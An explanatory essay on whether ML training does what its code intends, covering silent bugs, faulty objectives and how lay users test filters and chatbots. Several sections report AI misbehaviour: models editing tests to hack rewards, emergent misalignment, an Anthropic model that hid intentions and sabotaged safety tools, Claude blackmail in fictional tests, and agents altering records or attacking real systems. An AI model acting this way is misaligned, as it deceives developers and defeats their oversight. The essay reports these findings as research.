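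Measuring which part of training caused a change in behaviour would help developers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a mathematical framework for this. It describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

A model can also get a high reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program so that it passes some tests might edit the tests instead. Current models differ widely in how often they do this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan looked for reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

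Reward hacking makes it hard to say whether training was faithful, because the program that gives out the rewards is part of the training code. Suppose a grader should award a point when a solution passes ten tests, but also awards one when the solution quits before the tests have run. That grader doesn't meet its specification, so it has an ordinary bug that a test of the code could find. If the specification were "award a point unless a test fails", the same grader would be correct and the fault would be in the objective, but the model would learn the same trick. Gray Swan's figures can't show which kind of loophole, if either, these models encountered in training.

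### Training that spreads beyond its target

OpenAI's new reward changed how the chatbot answers people, which was the behaviour it applied to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect that was harder to foresee, in which language models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers want.

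*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a later experiment in which an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, was fine-tuned on risky financial data. The share of its answers that counted as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7 percent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

They then shifted the model's internal values in a direction they had found to correspond to honesty in the original model. This reduced the misaligned share to 24.2 percent with one method and 20.8 percent with another, and raised the honesty score above its starting level. Fine-tuning had therefore left the model's internal representation of honesty largely in place, even though the model acted on it less often.

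The bad behaviour probably spreads because training tends to produce one rule over others that fit the data equally well, as with the spam filter. A data set of bad financial advice fits both "give bad advice about money" and "give bad advice". *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reviews work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that different narrow data sets push a model in nearly the same internal direction. They later argued that the model learns the broad rule because the training procedure can reach it more easily than the narrow one.

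The same review describes a group that produced emergent misalignment with rewards that involved no harmful content, so screening the training data for harmful examples isn't enough to prevent it. It also describes how Dubiński and colleagues tried obvious remedies, such as diluting the bad data with good data or adding harmless fine-tuning afterwards. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data.

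A bug is unlikely to explain the effect, because several groups have produced it with different data and kinds of training. Someone who tested the fine-tuning code on the financial examples would have seen the model learn them as the algorithm prescribes. The algorithm's specification never covered how the model would behave outside those examples.

Anthropic found a similar effect in conditions closer to commercial training. Its November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes an experimental model that learned to hack the rewards when trained in real coding environments from the development of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it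 to do so. The article's headline says the model hid dangerous intent 70 percent of the time.

The training in this study was only partly faithful if the environments had loopholes that rewarded behaviour their designers didn't want. As with the grader above, some of these loopholes may have been bugs, in which case a good test of the environments would have found them and prevented the hacking. But the test wouldn't have shown that a model which cheats at programming exercises would also sabotage safety tools. This spread from cheating to sabotage is emergent, and it doesn't depend on whether the loophole was a bug or a badly chosen objective.

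### When good training doesn't spread

Training in good behaviour often doesn't spread as easily. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This training is meant to make a model behave as its developers want. He also says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

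The best-documented example is blackmail, which Claude models sometimes resorted to in tests with fictional scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If that's right, the models learned the behaviour from their training text, and no test of the training code would have detected the problem.

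Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced the blackmail but did not improve the results of a separate alignment assessment. The model had apparently learned little beyond how to behave in that kind of scenario. By contrast, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), stories about AIs that behave admirably, and practice in explaining why some actions are better than others all helped even in situations that looked nothing like the training.

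After reporting substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic published case studies on its Alignment Science blog in which agents altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. These results suggest that stopping a model from blackmailing people is a fairly narrow achievement. They don't show that the earlier repair failed, since the newer tests look for different things.

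There is also good evidence that a repair made through training can carry over to new settings, at least for a failure that people can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse. These failures could all be measured already, whereas OpenAI's release process had no measure of GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025.

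### Incidents with a known fault

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 look like wrong learned behaviour but also involve a definite fault outside the model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

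Anthropic eventually described four incidents, all in tests that the same partner had built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access". In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

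These are weak examples of faithful training gone wrong, because the known fault was in the configuration of the test. The models were following instructions that would have been harmless if the description of their surroundings had been true. In the terms of Russell and colleagues, an assumption about the environment had failed. Testing the environment, rather than the training code, would have found the connection. We could still ask whether a well-behaved model should have noticed that its targets were real, and Lindsey counts "cyber exploits directed at real people and systems" among the unwanted behaviours his team needs to explain.

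### Do larger models and broader data close the gap?

Many of these examples involve small models or narrow data, so it is reasonable to expect larger models trained on broader data to avoid the same errors. Fewer incorrect rules fit a more varied dataset, and a more capable model can learn more complicated correct ones.

The CoinRun results support the part about data. Moving the coin around within one-fifth of the level was enough to teach the agent to find it anywhere. The X-ray study provides weaker support. The model that Zech and colleagues trained on scans from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for the model trained only on NIH scans and 0.756 for the one trained only on Mount Sinai's. With 39 cases of pneumonia, these differences may be due to chance. Apparently, the broader data improved the model's performance in Indiana but also gave it a new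 shortcut, and its score on its own hospitals was the most misleading of the three.

Varying the training data helps if the variation covers the relevant cases. An agent trained on a hundred thousand CoinRun levels with the coin on the right learned nothing about coins on the left, and a hundred million such levels would not have changed that. Very broad data are more likely to cover the relevant cases, but they also include unwanted material, such as stories about evil AI.

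Anthropic has published figures that suggest larger models behave better. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists automated misalignment scores from the company's recent reports, on which lower is better:

| Model, from smaller to larger | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend is consistent, but the largest model's score is only about 16 percent lower than the smallest's. The comparison covers just four models, which may differ in more than size. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also cautioned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes such scores harder to interpret.

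When a model reasons about what a test is looking for, its score doesn't necessarily overstate how well it behaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason this way. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still informative.

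Emergent misalignment is evidence against the optimistic view. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, discussed it in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. According to Qureshi's summary, stronger models are more vulnerable to it. This may be because they are better at finding the general pattern behind a few examples, which usually helps, but not when the examples are bad.

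Scale also doesn't correct a bad objective. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. That later stage can change a model a great deal. IT之家 reports from the same article that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. Better pretraining therefore can't guarantee good behaviour after reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that flawed reward environments can directly teach models to chase scores.

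Gray Swan's results also suggest that a company's training methods matter a great deal. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking. Model size may explain some of the differences, since Google's Flash models are its smaller ones, but it probably doesn't explain why two companies took all seven places. If training rewards flattery or edited tests, a more capable model will probably be better at earning the reward, so its developers have to change the reward.

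## When the code is wrong and the behaviour looks right

Good behaviour is also poor evidence that the code is correct. Suppose Ana's two-word filter has the bug from the earlier example and divides every word count by all 200 messages. The faulty code calculates different scores from correct code but puts every possible message in the same folder.

| Words in the message | Work score, correct code | Work score, faulty code | Folder, either way |
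|---|---|---|---|
| "Invoice" | 94% | 96% | Work |
| "Dinner" | 23% | 31% | Family |
| Both | 75% | 87% | Work |
| Neither | 60% | 60% | Work |

The two filters therefore have the same accuracy on any mail, including the 50 held-out messages.

The bug matters more if the filter knows more words, because each known word in a message wrongly multiplies the odds of Work by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With ten such words the odds are about 58 times too high, so the filter would put some long letters from Ana's family in Work. But if she receives few long letters, its accuracy will hardly change.

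### Why training can hide a bug

Naive Bayes gets its numbers by counting, so a mistake in the counting stays in the model. Most other algorithms adjust their numbers until the error falls, and the adjustments can cancel out a bug. Suppose a company predicts delivery times by multiplying the distance $d$ by one learned number, and its drivers take 2 minutes per kilometre. A bug halves every distance before the program uses it. Training looks for whichever number gives the smallest error, so it settles on 4 instead of 2:

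$$4 \times \frac{d}{2} = 2d$$

Every prediction is right, but if an engineer fixes the bug without retraining the model, they will all be twice as long as they should be.

A model with one weight couldn't compensate if the bug halved only distances above 10 kilometres. A neural network with billions of weights has many more ways to compensate, and its error usually falls during training even when it can't compensate fully.

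*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Amazon, where the team built a system to check the training of language models. When one training program loaded the open model gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of 32 components. The matrices were square, so the swapped versions still fitted and the program raised no error. Training started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the system's whole-run checks. Those checks measure the stability of training, not the level of the loss, so passing them is weak evidence of good behaviour. Anyone who knew that the loss should start near 1.5 would have noticed the problem.

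### What happens when researchers plant bugs

*How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?* (Leotta, Olianas and colleagues, 2019) examined how often bugs affect the results of two scikit-learn programs, a neural network and a logistic regression (a simpler classifier). The researchers used a tool to make 1,308 faulty copies of the programs, each with one altered line. They ran every copy on nine data sets, six of them artificial, and compared its accuracy with the original's.

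| Outcome | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The altered line never ran | 39% | 51% |
| The altered line ran, and accuracy stayed the same | 25% | 25% |
| The program crashed or never finished | 27% | 18% |
| The program finished with a different accuracy | 9% | 5% |

About two-thirds of the runs with the neural network and three-quarters of those with logistic regression gave no sign of a bug. This is partly because some of the altered lines deal with settings or errors that never came up, so a bug there had no effect. Among the runs that reached the altered line, accuracy stayed the same in about 47 percent.

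Leotta and colleagues were most worried about bugs that do serious damage on rare occasions. They looked for copies that lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy on exactly one data set and no more than 5 on any of the other eight. They found 13, or 1 percent. One of these copies added a quantity that the original subtracted. Its accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points on eight data sets, improving slightly on one of them, but fell by 38 points on the ninth, where the task is to sort people into body-mass categories. Scikit-learn's own tests missed this bug and one of the other 12.

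The 20- and 5-point limits are arbitrary, and different limits would give a different count. The true number of such bugs could well be higher, because some of the copies that seemed harmless might fail on a tenth data set.

Xie and colleagues asked whether an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the bugs they planted in Weka. They used cross-validation, which splits the labelled data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. Their simulated data had five equally common classes, so guessing would be wrong 80 percent of the time. On the easiest data, the original nearest-neighbour program was wrong 0.06 percent of the time.

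Their metamorphic relations had exposed 19 faulty versions of that program. Thirteen of these had error rates of 40 percent or more on the easiest data, which would prompt an investigation. The other six had error rates below 1.6 percent, and one matched the original on all three kinds of data. Of the 20 faulty naive Bayes programs that the relations exposed, nine had error rates below 5.5 percent, and five of those matched the original's error rate of 0.07 percent.

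One of the six was the program with the broken distance routine, which ignores every feature except the last. It was wrong 1.55 percent of the time on the easiest data and 10.58 percent on harder data, where the original was wrong 3.95 percent of the time. A developer who had only the faulty program would see an error rate of about 11 percent on a fairly hard problem and have no reason to think it should be about 4 percent.

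### Real bugs that went unnoticed

Planted bugs may not resemble the ones programmers make, but real bugs go unnoticed too. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), an early survey, found 77 reproducible silent bugs among 1,168 reports about TensorFlow.

The best-documented case is BLOOM-176B, a language model trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the bug. Several GPUs each held a copy of certain small layers, and the copies should have stayed identical. The training software limits the size of each update, but the bug made it apply this limit to those layers on the first GPU only, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers found the problem after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

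The harm appears when someone merges the copies into one finished model. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and found that merging raised the model's loss on test data by 2.7 percent after 2,000 training steps and 4.7 percent after 4,000.

They also built TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules from training programs known to be good, such as "these copies must be equal", and checks whether a new run follows them. On 20 real silent errors, it detected 18 within one training step, while alarms based on loss, accuracy and gradient size detected two in total. The comparison slightly favours TrainCheck, because the researchers had chosen errors that were silent. Wen and colleagues provide a better guide to how common such errors are. They checked five new models on three training programs and found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. At least 16 of the silent ones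 were in runs that passed the whole-run checks.

Averages can also hide a bug that changes individual answers. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, found one in GCViT, an image classifier in a popular software library. The program cuts each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole image. When it processes several images together, it assigns the summaries in the wrong order, so some windows get the summary of a different picture. The classifier's scores for an image therefore depend on which other images are in the batch. Gwardys notes that nobody could see this from the loss or accuracy, and fixed it by changing one function call.

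Code that measures behaviour can also have bugs. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a video model could pick the physically possible clip in each of 506 pairs. Their scoring code wrongly included some empty entries in an average. Fixing this changed the results for 11 pairs, but six improved and five got worse, so the model's accuracy rose only from 48.3 to 48.5 percent.

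### When different code runs the same model

A model's behaviour also depends on the code that runs it. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program usually generates the responses and another calculates the weight updates. Both load the same weights and should give every token the same probability, but they add numbers in different orders and with different precision, so the probabilities differ slightly.

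*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect by comparing a standard response-writing program with a new one that matches the training program exactly, using a model with 30 billion parameters. With the standard program, the model improved at first, but after step 280 its score on a mathematics exam fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching program, the score reached 0.534.

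Each program might match the formulas within a reasonable tolerance when tested alone, but combining them is a mistake because the algorithm requires the responses to come from the same model that training updates. The fault didn't show in the score, which rose for the first 280 steps. The average difference between the two programs' token probabilities was also small, but a few tokens differed a lot. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that one such token can make training collapse. A token might have a probability above 0.4 in one program and only 0.01 in the other, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the response differ by about 0.001.

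Bugs can also appear after training has finished. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025:

- From August 5, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of its requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, after a routine change on August 29.
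- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever fit. A few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- A change to the code that chooses each token exposed a bug in a compiler. The program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, which happened to hide this bug, and removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

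Users complained from early August, but Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the problem. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

The first bug would have been hard to detect from a benchmark. It affected 0.8 percent of requests, so if it spoiled half of those answers, it would have lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, its score on a random set of 1,000 questions typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working code from broken code more reliably, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

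### A bug that made behaviour very bad

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a bug that anyone reading the output would have noticed. The researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people would rate lowest. The same bug reversed a second term, meant to keep the text close to ordinary language, and the output stayed fluent instead of turning into gibberish. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only after training had finished.

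This bug had such a large effect because it was in the objective. Training can often work around a bug in how the model turns inputs into outputs, since the objective still favours the right answers, but when the objective itself is wrong, more training makes the behaviour worse. A bug in the objective can also be much less obvious than this one. Wen and colleagues found a program that left the end-of-reply token out of the loss, so the model got no training in when to stop, even though its loss fell as usual.

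Code and behaviour can therefore be right or wrong in all four combinations.

| | Behaviour looks right | Behaviour is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code is right, as far as tests can tell | Weka's nearest-neighbour program broke none of its necessary relations and was wrong 0.06 percent of the time on easy data. | The CoinRun agents received the correct reward in training but ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. |
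| Code is wrong | BLOOM-176B's loss and accuracy stayed normal for ten days while copies of its layers drifted apart. | The model with the reversed reward wrote only sexually explicit text. |

### Finding the cause when a model misbehaves

A developer whose model misbehaves doesn't know whether the code is at fault. Leotta and colleagues list several other possible causes, including wrong labels, an unsuitable objective and training data that don't represent the inputs well. A sensible first test is to run the same weights in another program known to work. If the answers improve, the fault is probably in the code that runs the model, as it was in Anthropic's case. If they don't, five further tests can help narrow down the cause.

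1. Train the model on about ten examples and check that it fits them almost exactly. If it can't, the training code probably has a bug, though a badly chosen learning rate or a model that is too simple can have the same effect. (Correct naive Bayes code often fails this test.) A pass means little. When Gwardys planted bugs in 103 models, a similar test caught only 24 percent of them, and none of those that mixed up the examples partway through the network.

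2. Train it on data with a known answer. If it misses an obvious pattern, either the code is wrong or the tester has misjudged what the algorithm can learn. It is also worth shuffling the labels so that there is nothing to learn. Accuracy on new data should then fall to the level of guessing, and if it doesn't, the answers may be leaking into training or the scoring code may be wrong.

3. Compare the code with a second implementation, using the same data and starting weights. One training step is best, because small differences grow over many steps. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one program is wrong or the specification allows both results. The limit is hard to set. Wen and colleagues allow four times the normal noise. In the cases they examined, steps without a known defect reached 3.44 times the noise, and the defective steps that failed started at 4.35.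 If the two programs agree, they may still share a mistake.

4. Train again with several seeds. If the behaviour varies a lot, the data may not determine it, or training may be unstable. If every seed produces the same failure, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, but the code, data and objective all remain possible causes. Repeating a run with the same seed can reveal faulty hardware. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes defective GPUs that silently corrupted training at ByteDance, where a system that replays the exact work and data involved dealt with 40 incidents.

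5. Change only the data or only the objective, and leave the code alone. If the failure disappears, whatever changed is the likely cause. Zech and colleagues did this when they gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate. If the failure remains, the code becomes more suspect, but the developer may also have changed the wrong thing about the data.

The fifth test can mislead when a bug affects only certain data. The planted bug that caused a 38-point drop on the body-mass data would have seemed to disappear on any of the other eight data sets, so a developer who switched to one of them might have blamed the data. The developer can check this by running the second implementation on the data where the first one failed. If both programs fail in the same way, the data or the objective is a much more likely cause than a bug.

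Fixing a real bug may not improve a model's score, and can even lower it, because training may have been compensating for the bug. When Leotta and colleagues planted bugs, 14 percent of the runs in which the bugs changed the accuracy were more accurate than the original program. A team that accepted only fixes that raised the score would have left those bugs in.

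## What lay users want to know and how they can test for it

Ana wants to know whether the filter will be right about her messages, what kinds of message it gets wrong, and whether she will notice its mistakes. A developer who suspects a fault can run the weights in another program or train again with a new seed, but Ana can't do either because she has only her mail, her folders and perhaps ten minutes.

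A proof that the code is correct would answer none of these questions, because it would hold for any mailbox and any owner.

Kulesza and colleagues describe the user's problem as deciding "whether and when to rely" on an assistant. Only Ana can judge the filing, so someone has to ask her, but she won't answer many questions.

### Choosing which messages to check

According to Groce and colleagues, research on spreadsheets suggests that people will judge only a few test cases, perhaps fewer than ten. If Ana's filter is 88 percent accurate and she checks ten messages at random, she has a 28 percent chance of seeing no mistakes. Groce and colleagues therefore looked for ways to choose a few messages that the filter probably got wrong.

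One way is to show her the messages with the lowest confidence, which is the score for the chosen folder. With the two-word filter, messages that contain neither word come first, at 60 percent for Work. Those with both words follow at 75 percent, those with only "dinner" at 77 percent and those with only "invoice" at 94 percent. The anniversary message contains both words, so she would see it fairly early.

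Another is to show her the messages that are least like the training data. The program treats each message as a list of word counts and calculates the cosine distance between two messages $a$ and $b$:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The distance between two messages is 0 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. A message that reads only "invoice dinner" is 0.29 from one that reads only "invoice". The program averages each message's distance to all the training messages and shows the messages with the highest averages first.

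The last method finds the 20 words that reveal most about the right folder and picks the messages that contain the fewest of them. All three methods rely on things that ordinary software lacks. A payroll program, for example, has no training data to define a normal input and doesn't report how likely its answer is to be right.

Groce and colleagues tried the methods on three collections of text: 11,293 newsgroup posts in 20 categories, 5,485 Reuters news stories in eight, and 3,672 emails that one Enron employee had sorted into 25 folders. For each collection, they trained naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines on between 100 and 2,000 examples, with 20 different training sets at each size. Each method then selected between 5 and 25 of the remaining texts as tests, and the original labels served as the user's verdicts.

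All three methods found significantly more failures than random choice in all six combinations of collection and algorithm. Selecting tests by low confidence worked best in five combinations, and selecting by distance worked best in the sixth. The most striking result came from using low confidence to test a support vector machine that got only 3.5 percent of the Reuters stories wrong. Of the tests selected this way, 63 percent exposed failures. Someone who checked ten of those stories would find about six mistakes, whereas ten random stories would contain none about 70 percent of the time.

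Finding the same problem over and over doesn't explain the methods' success. When the researchers kept only one test from each group of similar texts and ran the experiment again, the best methods did slightly or moderately worse in some cases and slightly better in others.

These methods are designed to find mistakes, so the share of mistakes Ana finds is a poor guide to how often the filter makes them. If six of her ten messages are in the wrong folder, she may decide that the filter is useless, although it could sort 96.5 percent of her mail correctly.

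Without guidance, Ana might try a few typical messages, such as an ordinary meeting request and a note from her mother. Groce and colleagues simulated two versions of this approach. One chose the texts closest to the average of each category, and the other chose those with the most informative words. Neither usually did better than random choice, and sometimes they did significantly worse. Even a poor classifier gets typical texts right, so a user who tries only those will overestimate how well it works.

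### Confident mistakes

Some of the most important mistakes are surprise failures, where the model is wrong but reports high confidence. They may point to a larger problem with the training data, and a user who trusts the confidence score has no reason to look for them. A user who checks the least confident predictions first will almost always miss these failures, because they are at the bottom of the list.

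Suppose Ana's cousin writes her a long letter in Portuguese that includes the English word "invoice". The filter recognises only that word, so it sends the letter to Work with a score of 94 percent. If Ana checked the least confident results first, she would reach the letter last. But if the program ranks messages by their distance from the training data and counts every word, the letter comes close to the top, because it is unlike nearly everything in that data.

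The experiments mostly support this. Groce and colleagues counted a failure as a surprise if the model's confidence was above a threshold, and tried thresholds from 50 to 90 percent. In three of the six combinations, distance found surprise failures significantly more often than random choice at every threshold. It usually did well in the others too, but it did poorly with naive Bayes on the newsgroup posts. They suspect this was because the newsgroups overlap. Most mistakes there involved posts that could plausibly belong to two groups, which makes them ambiguous but not unusual.

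### Ten minutes with real users

To test whether people could use these methods, the researchers built an email-like program named WYSIWYT/ML after "What You See Is What You Test", an earlier system for spreadsheets. Green squares marked the messages most worth checking, and users could tick a predicted topic as right or cross it as wrong. Kulesza and colleagues reported the experiment in 2011 and Groce and colleagues did so again in 2014, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

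The 48 participants had little or no training in computer science. Each had ten minutes with each version of the program to look for mistakes in how a support vector machine had sorted 200 newsgroup messages by topic. The sorting was 85 percent accurate, so each set of messages contained 30 mistakes. Without suggestions, people found an average of 6.5.

| How the program chose its suggestions | Mistakes found, out of 30 | People who found one especially hard mistake |
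|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 12.2 | 9 of 24 |
| Greatest distance from the training data | 10.3 | 11 of 25 |
| Fewest informative words | 10.0 | 19 of 23 |

The hard mistake was a short question about the Mission Aviation Fellowship. It belonged under religion, but the classifier had confidently labelled it as computers. It contained none of the 20 informative words, so the last method gave it top priority. Kulesza and colleagues suggested combining the methods, which seems sensible. Even with the best method, people missed more than half of the mistakes.

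WYSIWYT/ML was also designed to save its users work. When someone ticked or crossed a message, the program copied that judgement to similar messages with the same predicted topic. People made an average of 55 judgements in ten minutes, and with the copies these covered 117 of the 200 messages. The researchers later applied the same judgements to a set of 1,448 messages and found that they covered 623.

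Those totals are less impressive than they look. The copied ticks were right 92 percent of the time, as often as the participants' own, but ticking every message without reading it would have been right about 85 percent of the time. In an average session, about four of the 55 copied ticks marked a mistake as correct. The copied crosses were right only 19 percent of the time, hardly better than crossing messages at random. The program did extend people's judgements, but of the "117 messages assessed", a person looked at roughly half and the program made a fairly good guess about the rest.

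The experiment also doesn't show that anyone would do this unprompted. The participants were mostly students, the messages dated from 1994, and none of the mail was the participants' own. Kulesza and colleagues expected people to test an assistant only when the benefit seemed worth the effort.

### Guessing what a general-purpose model can do

Ana's filter does one job, and she can test it on the many messages in her mailbox. A chatbot's users have no such collection of inputs. They also seldom see its training data or a confidence score, so they can't easily apply the methods above. Instead they ask it a few questions and guess how well it will answer others.

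Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them a model's answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. A model trained to predict these changes predicted a 46 percent chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

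A more capable model can be worse in practice if it leads people to misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose someone has ten questions of each type. With the first model, they soon learn to ask only the arithmetic questions, and all ten answers are right. With the second, they see it succeed at multivariable calculus, assume it can do the simpler kind too, and ask all 30 questions, so they get 10 wrong answers.

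To see whether this happened with real models, the researchers scored people's predicted expectations against the models' actual answers. If $b$ is a person's estimate of the chance that an answer is right, and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score before scaling is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

In the score, misplaced trust in a wrong answer counts $\alpha$ times as much as misplaced doubt about a right one. For a cautious person who relies on a model only when at least 99 percent sure it is right, $\alpha$ is 99. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569, for people willing to rely on a model when 50 percent sure. For the cautious, it had the worst, 0.379, compared with 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca.

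That last gap is small, and all eight models are now obsolete. Newer models answer far more of the questions correctly, so readers can learn little about them from these scores. But their abilities are still uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading systems as "jagged" because they do well on difficult benchmarks and still fail at some basic tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) likewise argues that people have very inaccurate intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from one task to another.

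Many users try models on their own work, which they call vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, and found that 82 percent had done this. They also found that 86 percent said a model had at some point felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

The researchers then simulated the practice. They rewrote programming problems to suit imaginary users, such as a beginner, and had AI judges compare two models' answers from that user's point of view. In one pairing, one model won 3 percent of the beginner's comparisons on the original problems and 77 percent on the personalised ones. Rewriting the problems without personalising them raised its share only to 6 percent. Real beginners might disagree with the AI judges, but the result suggests that a general ranking can be a poor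 guide for one person.

Trying a model on one's own work is a good way to find out whether it can handle that work. It is less useful for finding where the model fails, for the same reason that typical messages were poor tests of the classifiers. Users who want to find failures can include a few odd cases, such as last year's strangest customer complaint.

### Whether people notice

Vibe-testing works only if people can recognise a wrong answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether they can in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor and answered those again. In most of the experiments, the advisor was a language model told to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

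In the third experiment, the model was right in all of the first four conversations with some students and wrong in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the correct answer that the student had been most sure of. The table shows how often it talked students out of that answer.

| In the first four conversations, the model was | Students learned the right answer each time | Students got no feedback |
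|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad advisor. Without it, they followed the bad advisor at least as often as the good one (48 versus 38 percent, a difference that could easily be chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one, but they accepted its final answer 89 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the always-right model.

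These conditions are extreme, since no ordinary assistant is wrong every time and most aren't instructed to deceive. The students also had some defence against errors. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, which covered questions they had felt sure about, the model persuaded them 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. But when they knew little about a question, the model wasn't detectably more persuasive when it was right. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, as Jones and colleagues note, so they will have trouble catching the errors.

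Ana can check her filter whenever she sees a message, because she knows where it belongs. A chatbot user has to test the chatbot deliberately, by asking some questions whose answers they already know or can easily look up elsewhere.

Records of real conversations suggest that most people don't challenge chatbot answers within the chat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers containing something checkable. In 28.7 percent of the replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. This includes users who only asked "Are you sure?", which relies on the system that may have made the mistake to check itself. The records don't show whether anyone opened a link or looked something up elsewhere, so the true rate of checking could be higher.

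### Audits by users

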